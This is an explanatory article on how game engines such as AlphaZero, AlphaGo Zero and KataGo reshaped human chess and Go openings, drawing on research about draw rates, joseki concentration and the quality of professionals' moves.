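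Advancing the h-pawn works especially well against the Grünfeld Defence, in which Black places a bishop on g7, in front of the king. Against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in 2019, Carlsen let Black take a pawn on the far side of the board and pushed the h-pawn to h6, which drove the bishop into the corner. Nielsen considers Black's position strategically lost despite the extra pawn, although Mamedyarov drew the game. Doknjas reports that a new approach against the Grünfeld became sharply more popular from 2019, but gives no counts. Nielsen also describes a change in the Anti-Moscow Gambit. When he helped Viswanathan Anand prepare for the 2007 world championship, White advanced the h-pawn after move nine or not at all. AlphaZero advanced it on move nine, and Carlsen did the same in 2019.

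The third change concerns castling. In one position from the Vienna Variation of the Queen's Gambit, White had castled kingside in every earlier game, as general principles recommend. Black had kept the game level, partly by gaining time with threats against White's king. In 2019 Carlsen castled queenside against Levon Aronian, although his king had less shelter there. Sadler and Regan had found that AlphaZero tends to keep free squares around its own king in the opening. By that measure Carlsen's king was better placed, with four free squares to Aronian's two. Aronian had to defend very well to draw.

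Going by Nielsen's account, AlphaZero had played moves in the same spirit but not this one. Carlsen seems to have learned a principle from the engine and applied it to a new position. Copying a particular move can be riskier. In another line with Black, Carlsen borrowed a pawn sacrifice that AlphaZero had made in a training game. DeepMind had forced the engine to start that game from a position it rated poorly. The sacrifice was its best option there, which made it a good move but not evidence that the opening was good.

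### Have openings become more alike?

Engines have had little effect on the first move. Since the 1970s, 1. e4 has accounted for about 43% of Olson's master games, 1. d4 for 37%, 1. Nf3 for 11% and 1. c4 for 7%, and these shares have shifted by less than 10 percentage points during the engine era. Players' choices changed far more before engines. Between the 1860s and the 1940s, 1. e4 fell from 93% to about 42%. Black answered 1. d4 with 1...Nf6 in under 3% of games in the 1900s but in more than half in the 1920s, after a new school of players argued for attacking the centre from a distance instead of occupying it with pawns.

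Replies to 1. e4 may have become less varied, though. According to Olson, the Sicilian has made up 40% to 50% of them since the 1960s. If 1...e5 has risen from a fifth to almost two fifths, all other replies, including the French and the Caro–Kann, must have fallen from about a third to a fifth or less. These figures are rough, and Olson thinks most of the change in openings now happens after the third or fourth move.

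Chess openings have become more varied over the past century. In *The complex evolution of chess openings*, Hurtado (2026) counted the pairs of first moves by White and Black in every Chess Olympiad game from 1924 to 2024. The entropy of these pairs increased, partly because players tried more rare moves. This trend can't isolate the effect of engines, since it spans a hundred years in which the Olympiads also came to include many more countries. Still, the kind of narrowing that professional Go openings went through after 2016 is hard to find in chess.

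*Mixture of Masters* (2026) nevertheless describes it as a central concern in the chess community that relying on engines may be making everyone play alike. This concern is about style, and it could be justified even if the mix of openings has stayed the same, because two players who choose different openings may both be following an engine.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove looked for the effect of better engines in the results of 3.9 million classical tournament games. About 24% ended in draws before the pandemic and 28% after it. A change in who was playing doesn't explain the increase, because the share of draws also rose, from 30% to 34%, when the same two people met with the same colours in both periods. Stronger players draw more often, and after the pandemic players rated 2000 drew with each other about as often as players rated 2144 had before it. Ratings hardly changed, which makes sense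 if nearly everyone improved, since a rating only measures a player's strength relative to others.

This fits the idea that people learned to play better from the free neural engines of 2020. However, the researchers had no data on moves, preparation or engine use. Stockfish 12 appeared while the pandemic was disrupting tournaments, so players may also have improved because they had more time to study.

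### Why players avoid the engine's first choice

*Game Intelligence* (2023), an analysis of more than a billion chess moves, notes that elite players all prepare with engines, so the engines' top-ranked moves don't surprise them. Games that follow those moves often end in draws.

Suppose White can choose between move A, the engine's top choice, and move B, which is slightly worse. Counting a draw as half a point, White can expect to score 0.52 with A against an opponent who remembers the right replies and 0.62 against one who doesn't. With B, the scores are 0.50 and 0.62. If 90% of opponents have studied A but only 30% have studied B, A scores 0.53 on average and B scores 0.58, so White should play B, at least until enough opponents have studied it. This reasoning would lead players to favour some moves while they are rare, and Lappo and colleagues found such a bias for certain moves. An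 engine training by self-play can't gain an advantage this way, because the same network plays both sides.

How hard a line is to play also matters, because an engine's evaluation assumes that both sides will continue correctly. An advantage is of little use to a player who can't find the moves that preserve it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) measured how hard the engine's main line is to find in about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners and intermediate players, the lines remained hard across a wide range of evaluations, whatever the opening. A move with a lower evaluation but an easier follow-up may therefore be the better practical choice.

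*Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) used Stockfish at three reduced strengths to test whether the best opening depends on a player's strength, as players often conclude. At each strength, the engine played 290 games with each of ten White first moves and each of ten Black replies to 1. e4. The leading opening changed with strength, but chance could explain the changes. With 290 games, an opening's score has a standard error of two to three percentage points, so the experiment could have missed small differences. Reducing the standard error of the gap between two openings to one point would take 3,000 to 5,000 games with each. Another limitation is that a weakened engine may not play like a weaker person.

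### Predicting human moves

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, the developers of Maia, an engine designed to imitate people, tested how often various engines chose the move that a person had played (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). They took games from the free website Lichess and sorted them into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. Each group had 10,000 games, or roughly half a million positions. They skipped the first five moves by each side, which people often know by heart, to test the engines on moves that people had to think about.

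| Engine | Human moves matched, in its best rating group |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version listed | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version listed | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100–1199 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900–1999 | 52.9% |

Stockfish predicted human moves better when it looked one move ahead than five (counting each side's moves separately), although searching deeper makes it a stronger player. Beyond a depth of about eleven, searching deeper made almost no difference to its predictions. The strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela still matched the most human moves. At every depth, Stockfish matched stronger players better than weaker ones, so limiting its search did not make it play like a typical beginner.

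Maia has the same kind of network as AlphaZero, but it was trained on 12 million human games per rating group to predict the next human move. It plays without search. When the researchers added a small search, of the kind that gives AlphaZero much of its strength, Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves dropped by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The engines also differed from one another. The strongest Leela and the depth-15 Stockfish chose the same move in only 47% of positions, about as often as Leela matched the group of people it matched best. Many of these disagreements were probably between moves of nearly equal strength. All the engines matched people more often when the best move was clearly better than the second best, as when a player has to recapture a piece.

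### Freestyle chess

Players can also avoid an opponent's memorised openings by changing the starting position. In Chess960, also called Fischer Random or Freestyle chess, the pawns start as usual but the pieces behind them stand in a random order, which is the same for both sides. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours (16 ways), the queen takes any of the six remaining squares, and the knights take two of the last five (10 ways). The king and rooks fill the other three squares, with the king in the middle, so there are 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions.

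The former world champion Bobby Fischer devised the variant in the 1990s to put creativity ahead of preparation, as the Hindustan Times guide *Shuffle the back rank, keep the score* (2026) explains. The worry about memorised openings is much older (a Dutch enthusiast proposed random starting positions in 1792), but engines made it more urgent. All twelve classical games of the 2018 title match between Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana ended in draws, and TechSpot describes the fear that perfect preparation had brought chess to a "draw death". Carlsen defended his title once more in 2021, then declined to do so again and later became an advocate and co-founder of Freestyle chess.

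Kramnik favoured changing the rules instead. One of the variants in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* forbids castling, which eliminates the main line of the Berlin. Both approaches make existing opening theory much less useful, but players could develop new theory for a single new set of rules, whereas nobody can memorise deep analysis for 960 positions. Freestyle players can still learn general ideas from engines, such as advancing the rook's pawn.

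In 2006 Levene and Bar-Ilan thought Chess960 was unlikely to replace ordinary chess in the near future. It hasn't, but it has become an official part of the sport. After Carlsen won the first Grand Slam tour in 2025, FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, announced an official Freestyle world championship in Weissenhaus, Germany. Carlsen beat Caruana in the final in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *FIDE Freestyle Chess World Championship 2026*. The German chess site Perlen vom Bodensee reported that the organisers decided against another tour in 2026 to concentrate on the championship. The next championship, due in February 2027, will have an open and a women's section. ChessBase's *Road to Weissenhaus 2027* (2026) lists online qualifiers for November and January. In October 2026, FIDE's General Assembly approved plans for a separate Chess960 rating system,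 according to ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026).

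## What AlphaGo Zero learned about Go without human games

DeepMind tested what human games contribute to a Go engine by training two networks built the same way, one on human games and the other through self-play alone. Silver and colleagues report the comparison in the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, which also records the corner sequences the engine played as it learned.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The record of corner sequences comes from the first run, which lasted three days and 4.9 million games. The second run used a network with twice as many blocks and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Both runs started with the rules, a way of scoring finished games, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. AlphaGo Zero also had to learn not to fill its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, whereas every earlier program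 had a built-in rule against doing so.

### Which joseki appeared and what replaced them

The researchers tracked five joseki that are common in professional games: the small avalanche, attach and draw back, the knight's move pincer, the 5-3 point press and a pincer line involving the 3-3 point. All five appeared during the three days of training. Each is six to twelve moves long, too long to arise by chance.

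The timeline marks only the first time each joseki occurred, though, not how often it was played. None of the five ever reached a frequency above 0.4%, and the rarest stayed below 0.003%. Such low frequencies are possible even if the engine rated every move highly, because a long sequence appears only if both sides choose the expected move every time. If each of twelve moves had an even chance, the whole joseki would appear once in 4,096 attempts, or about 0.02% of the time.

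A second timeline shows five corner sequences the researchers picked out, each the most common in some batch of self-play games. A batch was 25,000 games and took about 20 minutes. After ten hours the most common sequence was a weak corner move. After 47 hours it was an invasion at the 3-3 point that professionals also play. AlphaGo Zero later found a new variation of this invasion and played it more often, and by the end of training the joseki it played most were previously unknown variants.

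In this case the engine reached a human sequence and then moved on to a new variation. It is harder to say how much better the new variation is. The timeline covers a single run, and another run might have settled on something else, as different runs did with the Ruy Lopez in chess.

Some human patterns are missing from the AlphaGo Zero games that DeepMind published. Suppose Black has a stone on the 4-4 point and White approaches it from both sides. Black's traditional answer was to wedge a stone in between, which 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* traces back to a game from 1881. AlphaGo Zero never does this in the published games and instead attaches a stone to one of the attackers. AlphaGo Master also seems to avoid the wedge, but it usually made a solid connection instead. The set of games is too small to show whether AlphaGo Zero rates the wedge as bad or just slightly worse.

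### Why ladders came late

Silver and colleagues describe three self-play games from the first run. At 3 hours, the engine captures stones greedily, much like a human beginner. At 19 hours, its play shows the fundamentals of territory, influence, and life and death (whether a surrounded group can avoid capture). At 70 hours, the game contains several battles at once, and White wins by half a point. This progression resembles a person's, except that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, which people learn in their first lessons, much later than these other basics.

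In a ladder, a group has only one liberty (an empty point next to it) left. Its owner adds a stone, which gives it two. The attacker fills one, so the owner has to add another stone, and the chase zigzags diagonally across the board. If nothing is in the way, the group reaches the edge and is captured, and each added stone has made the loss bigger. If one of the owner's stones lies in the path, the group connects to it and escapes. The attacker's stones are then scattered along the route with gaps between them, and the attacker usually loses far more than the original group was worth.

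Each step of a ladder repeats the one before, so a beginner can skip to the end by looking along the diagonal for a stone. Spight (2017), in *DeepZenGo thread*, a discussion on a Go forum, points out that people can work out basic ladders by logic. AlphaGo Zero had no such shortcut. A ladder between opposite corners takes about fifty moves, and the engine's search divided 1,600 playouts per move among many continuations. Unless the network already gives a high probability to every step of the chase, very few playouts reach the end, where the result becomes clear. This is probably why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, although the researchers did not test an explanation.

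*ELF OpenGo* (2019) presents another self-taught engine, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero that beat top professionals 20–0. That engine also mishandled ladders often, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). An engine can therefore outplay the best humans while lacking something every human player knows. Teachers start with ladders because the logic is easy to explain, but that doesn't make ladders easy for a network to learn.

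The rest of the learning order is less certain because the researchers inferred it from the games rather than by measuring concepts inside the network, which McGrath and colleagues later did for chess.

### The same network with and without human games

AlphaGo Zero is best known for winning 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. That score doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out human games, because the two programs also differed in other ways. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new network designs on identical data, a newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the older program's two networks into one added about 600 more.

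For a fairer test, they trained the 20-block network for three days on amateur games from the Go server KGS. It learned to predict the next human move and the winner. With this network the engine was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play. The researchers also tested the networks, without search, on a separate collection of professional games:

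| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| 20 blocks | Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| 40 blocks | Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, where a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1. Giving both players a 50% chance in every position would produce an error of 0.25. The human-trained network was thus better at guessing what a professional would play, while the self-play networks were better at guessing who would win. (A sentence in the accepted manuscript says that the human-trained network also predicted results better, but the error figures show the opposite.)

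AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the network trained on human games but predicted human moves less accurately. Silver and colleagues concluded that it may be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". If it had learned to play as people do, but more accurately, one might expect it to predict their moves at least as well as the weaker network did.

The figures give this only modest support. At predicting professional moves, a network trained without human games came within 5.3 percentage points of one trained only on human games. The 40-block network came closer still, so more training and a bigger network did not make its choices less human. But the test probably understates the gap. The human-trained network learned from amateur games on KGS, and its accuracy fell from 60.4% on KGS games it had not seen to about six points lower on professional games. A network trained on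 professional games would presumably have done better.

The comparison of how well the networks predicted results has a similar problem. To keep the human-trained network from memorising who won each game, the researchers gave results only a hundredth of the usual weight in its training. This low weight and the difference between amateur and professional games may both have contributed to its larger error.

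A professional's move can be good even when AlphaGo Zero would play a different one. Many positions offer several good moves, and two professionals may well choose different ones. The network trained on human games also failed to predict 46% of the professionals' moves, and nobody would call all of those moves mistakes. The blogger Gavin argues that because AlphaGo Zero is far stronger than any human and chooses a different move from professionals half the time, the best humans must play suboptimally at least half the time, but this doesn't follow from the move figures.

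The figures also describe the network's first guess, the move it picks before any search, which is not superhuman. Playing without search, the 40-block network had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. With search, it reached 5,185. Silver and colleagues do not report how often the network agrees with professionals when it uses search.

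AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, is a rougher comparison. It used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-written features. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days beat it 89–11. Human games evidently gave an engine a head start and no lasting advantage, though the hand-written features may also have affected this result.

### The early invasion at the 3-3 point

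The 3-3 invasion shows how an engine's judgement can differ from a human's. Suppose White has a stone on the 4-4 point in the lower left corner, with no other stones nearby. Go players letter the columns from the left and number the rows from the bottom, so White's stone is on D4 and the 3-3 point is C3.

Black invades at C3, and White blocks at D3. Black extends to C4, White bends around at C5, Black bends around at B5, and White extends to C6. Each side then adds one more stone on the left, for a total of eight moves. In the textbook sequence, Black continues at D2, under White's stone at D3. White stops this at E2, and Black connects at C2. White finishes at F3, which protects against a cut at E3 because a black stone there would now have white stones on three sides.

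Black has secured the corner, and White has a strong wall facing the rest of the board. The old objection was that the wall is worth much more than the corner early in the game, when most of the board is still empty. The professional Xu Ying recalls in *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017) that teachers never let children play the 3-3 point so early. Lin (2017) explains in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that players considered the invasion only when approaching from outside was unattractive, for example because White already had stones on both sides.

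AlphaGo left out the last four moves. It is Black's turn after eight moves and again after twelve, so stopping early doesn't gain Black a turn, but it does leave White weaker. Resigning in Sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 1*, an article on a Go strategy blog, explains that the stones on E2 and F3 make it very hard for Black to do anything along the bottom. Without them, Black can reduce White's influence from that side later, and White still has a weak point at D5, where Black could cut.

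This leaves Black's corner slightly less secure. But the group can live even if White moves there first, so White gains little by doing so. Baker and Fan (2017) point out in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that Black can also decide later whether to complete the joseki or escape along the left side.

Lin calls the exchanges a blind spot because everyone who had learned the joseki played them automatically. In 2017, players still considered White's wall far superior after the full textbook sequence. They may therefore have judged the final position correctly but wrongly assumed that Black had to play the whole sequence.

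The professional Li Zhe took the idea further, arguing that the invasion removes the base of White's 4-4 stone, so the wall itself may come under attack. White can instead keep the corner by bending around Black's stones a second time, but Black captures a stone on the outside and gets the next free move. Some other lines depend on whether a ladder works, so an engine that misread ladders could misjudge them.

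AlphaGo Master played the early invasion before DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero. Lin finds it in two of Master's online games against professionals, at move 19 against Kim Jiseok and at move 29 against Gu Zihao. Discovering the invasion therefore did not require learning without human games. However, if people always played the exchanges, Master is unlikely to have learned from human games to omit them, and presumably learned to do so through the self-play that followed.

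Master was first trained on human games but still departed from them, and the invasion was not AlphaGo's only departure. Baker and Fan show a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line to keep White's groups apart, despite a Go saying that playing there leads only to defeat.

After 47 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero favoured a 3-3 invasion, which shows that an engine could also arrive at the invasion from random play. This is weaker evidence that the engine rediscovered old human theory, because although Silver and colleagues call the sequence common in professional play, professionals had already been experimenting with Master's invasion for months by October 2017.

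### Did AlphaGo Zero play more like a human?

Mok Jin-seok, coach of the South Korean national team, had seen only a few of AlphaGo Zero's games when the paper came out, but had the impression that it played more like a human than its predecessors did, even though they had learned from human games. In a commentary that Nature printed with Singh's *A big step for AI*, Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association wrote that AlphaGo Zero's openings and endgames had converged on human ones, but that some of its middle-game judgements were "truly mysterious".

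The self-play network matched fewer professional moves than the human-trained one, which counts against Mok's remark, but only indirectly. The human-trained network was built for the experiment and was neither of the engines Mok had in mind, and Silver and colleagues give no comparable figure for Master.

Professionals had also said that an earlier version of AlphaGo played like a human. In SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGo “plays just like a human,” says top ranked Go player* (2016), Myungwan Kim, who holds the highest professional rank, described the version that beat Fan Hui as gentle and patient, in the Japanese style.

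Human play had also changed in the meantime. Mok said that AlphaGo had felt like an alien opponent at first but had become familiar with experience, and that Go players had already been imitating its earlier versions. After months of this, a new engine with a similar style could seem more human than Master had, even if it was no closer to how people played before 2016.

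## How professional Go openings changed after 2016

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but Go players could not use the program, and for almost a year they could only study its games. In February 2017, the public release of an engine called Leela let professionals analyze any position. The corner sequences in their games changed within a few years, and researchers could measure by how much because Go has detailed records of professional games.

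### Corner patterns before and after Leela

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, collected 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a standard pattern, roughly what Go players call a joseki, as the first eight moves that the two players made in turn within one corner. They found 80,952 patterns in 52,507 of the games, or about one and a half per game, so the total presumably includes repeats of the same pattern.

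For each year, they calculated each pattern's share of all these occurrences. The pattern that became the most popular after Leela's release rose from about 0% before the release to 18.7% shortly afterwards. Four of the five most popular patterns of the later period had hardly ever appeared in earlier professional games. The five most popular patterns of the earlier period quickly fell out of use.

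Play also became more concentrated. The four most common patterns of each year had together made up between 8% and 13% of the total for about fifteen years, and then their share rose to 37%. Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + … ,

where s₁ is the share of the first pattern, s₂ that of the second, and so on. If n patterns are all equally common, each has a share of 1/n, and the sum is n × (1/n)² = 1/n. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives an effective number of patterns, much like the effective number of first moves in chess. The index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05. Since 1/0.005 is 200 and 1/0.05 is 20, this is like going from 200 equally used patterns to 20.

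The actual distribution was much more uneven than twenty equally common patterns. A pattern with a share of 18.7% adds 0.187², or 0.035, to the index. If the peaks fell in the same year, that one pattern accounts for most of the increase. Because shares are squared, rare patterns add almost nothing to the index, so many of them could have remained in use while barely affecting it.

Professionals also began to play standard patterns faster and spend more time later in the game, possibly because they had already worked through the patterns at home with an engine.

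The strongest players changed the most. Choi and colleagues compared the top and bottom tenths of professionals in each year's ranking, assigning each pattern to the player who started it. Before Leela, the two groups' patterns were about equally concentrated. By 2021, the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns played by the top group and 52.6% of those played by the bottom group. In 2003, the same ten had made up 4.02% and 2.48%.

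Choi and colleagues think this is because engines recommend moves without explaining them, so it takes a very good player to see why a pattern works and how to continue from it. That may be part of it, but leading professionals can also earn more than $100,000 in prize money, which gives them more reason to study and probably more time. The rankings alone can't show how much is due to better understanding and how much to more study.

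### Were engines responsible?

The study has no comparison group, because every professional gained access to Leela at the same time. Choi and colleagues rely instead on how stable the patterns had been before 2017. This is fairly convincing for the favourite pattern, since it is hard to think of a reason other than Leela why a sequence that nobody played would suddenly account for almost a fifth of the total.

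It is harder to say which engine players learned it from. AlphaGo Master won sixty online games against professionals in January 2017, only a month before Leela's release, so yearly figures can't separate the two engines' influence.

Go openings have also changed dramatically without engines. In *Shinfuseki*, Rapley (2025) studies the style that Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen launched in the autumn of 1933. The style emphasised speed and the centre of the board, and it attracted both amateurs and professionals. Rapley argues, however, that the change was less straightforward than its reputation as a revolution suggests.

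Openings began to lose variety before superhuman engines appeared. Beheim mapped openings to a depth of fifty moves and found that during the Internet Era, players were already abandoning some regions of the map and concentrating in others. Choi and colleagues found stability before 2017, but the two findings are compatible because Beheim compared whole-board openings and Choi and colleagues compared single corners. Professionals could have been settling on fewer overall plans while still using many different joseki.

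The eight-move limit hides some changes. The old textbook version of the 3-3 invasion and AlphaGo's shorter version start with the same eight moves, so they count as one pattern, even though AlphaGo's innovation was to leave out the last four moves. The researchers also excluded corners where the moves did not alternate, which happens when one player ignores a move and plays elsewhere.

Choi and colleagues report that the new joseki patterns are better than the old ones. A joseki is supposed to leave both sides with an equal result, and an engine's estimate of the winning chances varies less during the new patterns than during the old ones.

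Judging an opening by an engine's estimate of the position is partly circular. The estimate already assumes good play by the engine's own standards, so it hardly changes when a player makes the engine's top-ranked move and usually drops when the player makes another. An engine will therefore rate a sequence copied from it as balanced, and similar engines probably will too, whether or not it is. The engines' results against professionals are a separate and better reason to trust their judgement. Even so, the estimate describes how engines would play on from the position, and an old joseki that they rate as uneven could have been fair between two people who understood what to do next.

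### Did professionals' moves get better?

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They graded only the first sixty moves of each game. For every position they compared KataGo's win rate for its own preferred move with its win rate for the move the professional had chosen:

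quality = 100 − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the professional's move).

A move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100. If KataGo gives its own move a 52% chance of winning and the professional's move 49%, the professional's move scores 97.

The quality of professional play hardly changed from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. The analysis allowed for differences between individual players, so a stronger new generation can't easily explain the rise.

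Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in their collection. They subtracted that move's number from 60 to get a novelty score, so a game that first differs at move 10 scores 50, and one that first differs at move 20 scores 40. Novelty normally declines over the years because each new game makes it harder to be original, but it jumped after 2016.

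Then they estimated how the quality of novel and familiar moves had changed, allowing for the player and the move number:

| | Change in quality after 2016 | Gap between novel and familiar moves |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | +0.60 | |
| Novel moves | +1.11 | −0.61 before, −0.09 after |

An improvement of 0.6 percentage points of win rate per move would put a player about 18 points ahead by move 60, since each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves. This assumes an opponent who still plays as people did before 2016. If both players have studied with engines, the gains cancel out.

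The paper's title gives novelty more credit than these figures support. Novel moves used to be worse than familiar ones and became nearly as good. Each game also has only one first novel move, and an extra gain of half a point on one move in sixty raises the average by less than 0.01 points, whereas the general improvement was about 0.6. Novelty could still have helped indirectly, if an original move led to positions that players handled better, but Shin and colleagues leave the question of cause for future research.

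The increase in novelty is consistent with Choi and colleagues' finding that variety fell, because the two studies make different comparisons. Novelty compares a game with earlier games, while variety compares it with others played in the same year. If nearly all players replace the old joseki with the same few new ones, their games will differ from past games but resemble each other.

### The memorisation objection

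Professionals could have improved their scores simply by learning the engine's moves by heart. Shin and colleagues considered this and ran several tests:

- About 40% of all the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice. When the researchers removed these, the remaining moves still showed an increase in quality after 2016.
- By move 21, 99% of games had left the record. Players could hardly have memorised what to do in a position that had never occurred, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too.
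- When an opponent departed from the engine's line, the quality of the reply to that departure also rose.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games that an engine had played against itself, and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory. If professionals had merely copied novel sequences from engines, many of these would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), a blog post by a competitive Go player, argues that these tests treat Go too much like chess. Chess players memorise whole positions, because every piece can matter to the next move, while Go players memorise sequences in the corners. Early in the game the corners have little effect on one another, so a player can be following known sequences in all four while the board as a whole is new. In one practice game, the position at move 7 was already absent from a database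 of 80,000 games, but by move 36 both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

If players knew just twenty patterns and could use any of them in any corner, they could fill the four corners in 20⁴, or 160,000, ways, and in many more if the order of play is counted. Nearly every game would be a new combination of known patterns. The 600,000 added engine moves amount to about 10,000 openings of sixty moves each, far too few to cover the combinations.

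The test that removed matching moves has a similar weakness. In the opening, an engine often rates more than ten moves almost equally, and professionals know many of them. The test would therefore count a memorised second choice as independent thinking. A reply to an opponent who departs from the engine's first choice may also be memorised, since the departure may be a well-known alternative.

The objection doesn't prove that professionals only memorised. It does mean that an improvement between moves 21 and 50 is what either explanation would predict, so later moves are more informative:

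| Moves | Change in quality after 2016 | Would memorised corners explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Improved | Yes |
| 21–50 | Improved | Yes, because many corner sequences are still in progress |
| 51–60 | Not among the stages where Shin and colleagues report a gain | Yes, if most known sequences have ended by then |
| After 60 | No improvement, in an earlier study by some of the same researchers | Yes |

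A typical game lasts around 240 moves. If professionals had absorbed the engine's way of thinking, their play would probably also have improved somewhat in the last 180, when groups start to affect each other and players cannot rely on memory. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) analysed 749,190 moves in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* and also found the largest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement with the engine's suggestions. On balance, the evidence suggests that the measured improvement came mainly from memorisation.

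The measurement may make the later stages look worse than they were, though. In the blog post's test on an empty board, an engine gave White a 60% chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 but only 44% with 6.5, so one point of score was worth 16 percentage points of win rate. Later in a game, one side is often well ahead. A one-point mistake may then barely change the win rate, and a player with a 10% chance of winning can't lose 15 percentage points however badly they play.

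According to the post, this explains why early mistakes appear so large, and is fairly harmless when comparing the same stage of the game in different years. But it also weakens the post's argument, because if many games are nearly decided by move 100, professionals could have become noticeably more accurate without much change in their win-rate losses. Measuring mistakes in points of score would be a fairer test.

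### Changes after the opening

The character of the middle game seems to have changed, whether or not its quality did. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depended on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They repeatedly placed an extra stone on a random empty point and used KataGo's predictions of who would own each point to see which groups and disputed areas shifted together.

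They built a network from these results and the distances between groups, in which a strong link means that two parts of the board are hard to settle separately. Their measure, tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix of link strengths. It is high when many parts of the board are tied together, so that a single move can affect several of them.

Total tension over the first 200 moves was fairly stable until 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Professionals since 2016 play with more tension than their predecessors and come close to the neural engine Leela Zero, whose tension is only slightly higher than theirs around the middle of the game.

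Higher tension does not mean better play. Random play produces more tension than professional play because it leaves many weak groups unsettled, and beginners produce more because they get into uncoordinated local fights. Cerioli and colleagues also found that human error rates rise steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate. They suggest that professionals have learned to enter more complicated positions but still find them hard to handle.

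Imitation of programs does not easily explain why the increase began so early. Cerioli and colleagues point out that its start coincides with the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, but these were still much weaker than professionals in 2008. Imitation better explains the surge after 2016. However, that surge could be partly a side effect of the new openings, if these leave more groups unsettled when the middle game begins. In that case, professionals would not have needed to learn anything new about the middle game.

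### Training with KataGo

Michelle Kim's February 2026 report for MIT Technology Review, *AI is rewiring how the world’s best Go players think*, describes how professionals work with engines ten years after AlphaGo. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, opens KataGo every morning. The program marks its preferred move with a blue spot, and he rearranges the stones to try to work out why the program chose it. He spends more than ten hours a day with engines, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 on his two-stone handicap match against KataGo.

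A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that 37.5% of Shin Jin-seo's moves matched a Go engine's, against an average of 28.5% for all players. This has helped earn him the nickname "Shintelligence".

Strong players often choose the engine's move without having seen it, if only because some moves are obvious, so such figures don't measure the share of moves a player has copied. In the professional games that Shin and colleagues graded, about 40% of moves matched KataGo's first choice, even though most of the seven decades they covered came before strong engines existed. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because this figure is for openings and different engines and settings would give different results. Shin Jin-seo's lead over the average may come partly from imitation and partly from being better at Go.

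The players' accounts are better evidence of copying. Many told MIT Technology Review that their first fifty moves are often identical to what the engine suggests. The commentator Park Jeong-sang said that basic moves that used to be common sense have disappeared. Kim Chae-young, one of the leading female players, had learned the game from her father, also a professional. She said that "the intuition I had built up over the years turned out to be wrong" and felt that she had to start again.

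Some of the best-known players dislike the result. Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo Master in 2017, complained in 2021 that seeing the same openings over and over was "very tiring and painful to watch". Lee Sedol, who retired three years after his own defeat, learned Go as an art and no longer considers it one if players take their moves from an answer key. Players used to show their personalities in their openings. Lee was known for provocative moves that led to chaos, and Ke for agile and imaginative ones.

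Others value engines because anyone can train with them. Top-level training in Korea used to mean studying under leading male players, whose circles were hard for women to enter. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, thinks engines have made training conditions much better for women. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. Kim Chae-young checked top male players' games with KataGo and found that they make plenty of mistakes, which made them seem less invincible. These individual successes don't establish how much of women's progress is due to engines.

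MIT Technology Review also reports that engines have narrowed the gap between players by helping everyone perfect their openings. This could be true even though the new patterns were found to be adopted more by top professionals than by weaker ones, because a weaker player who learns only some of the engine's openings may still avoid falling behind early.

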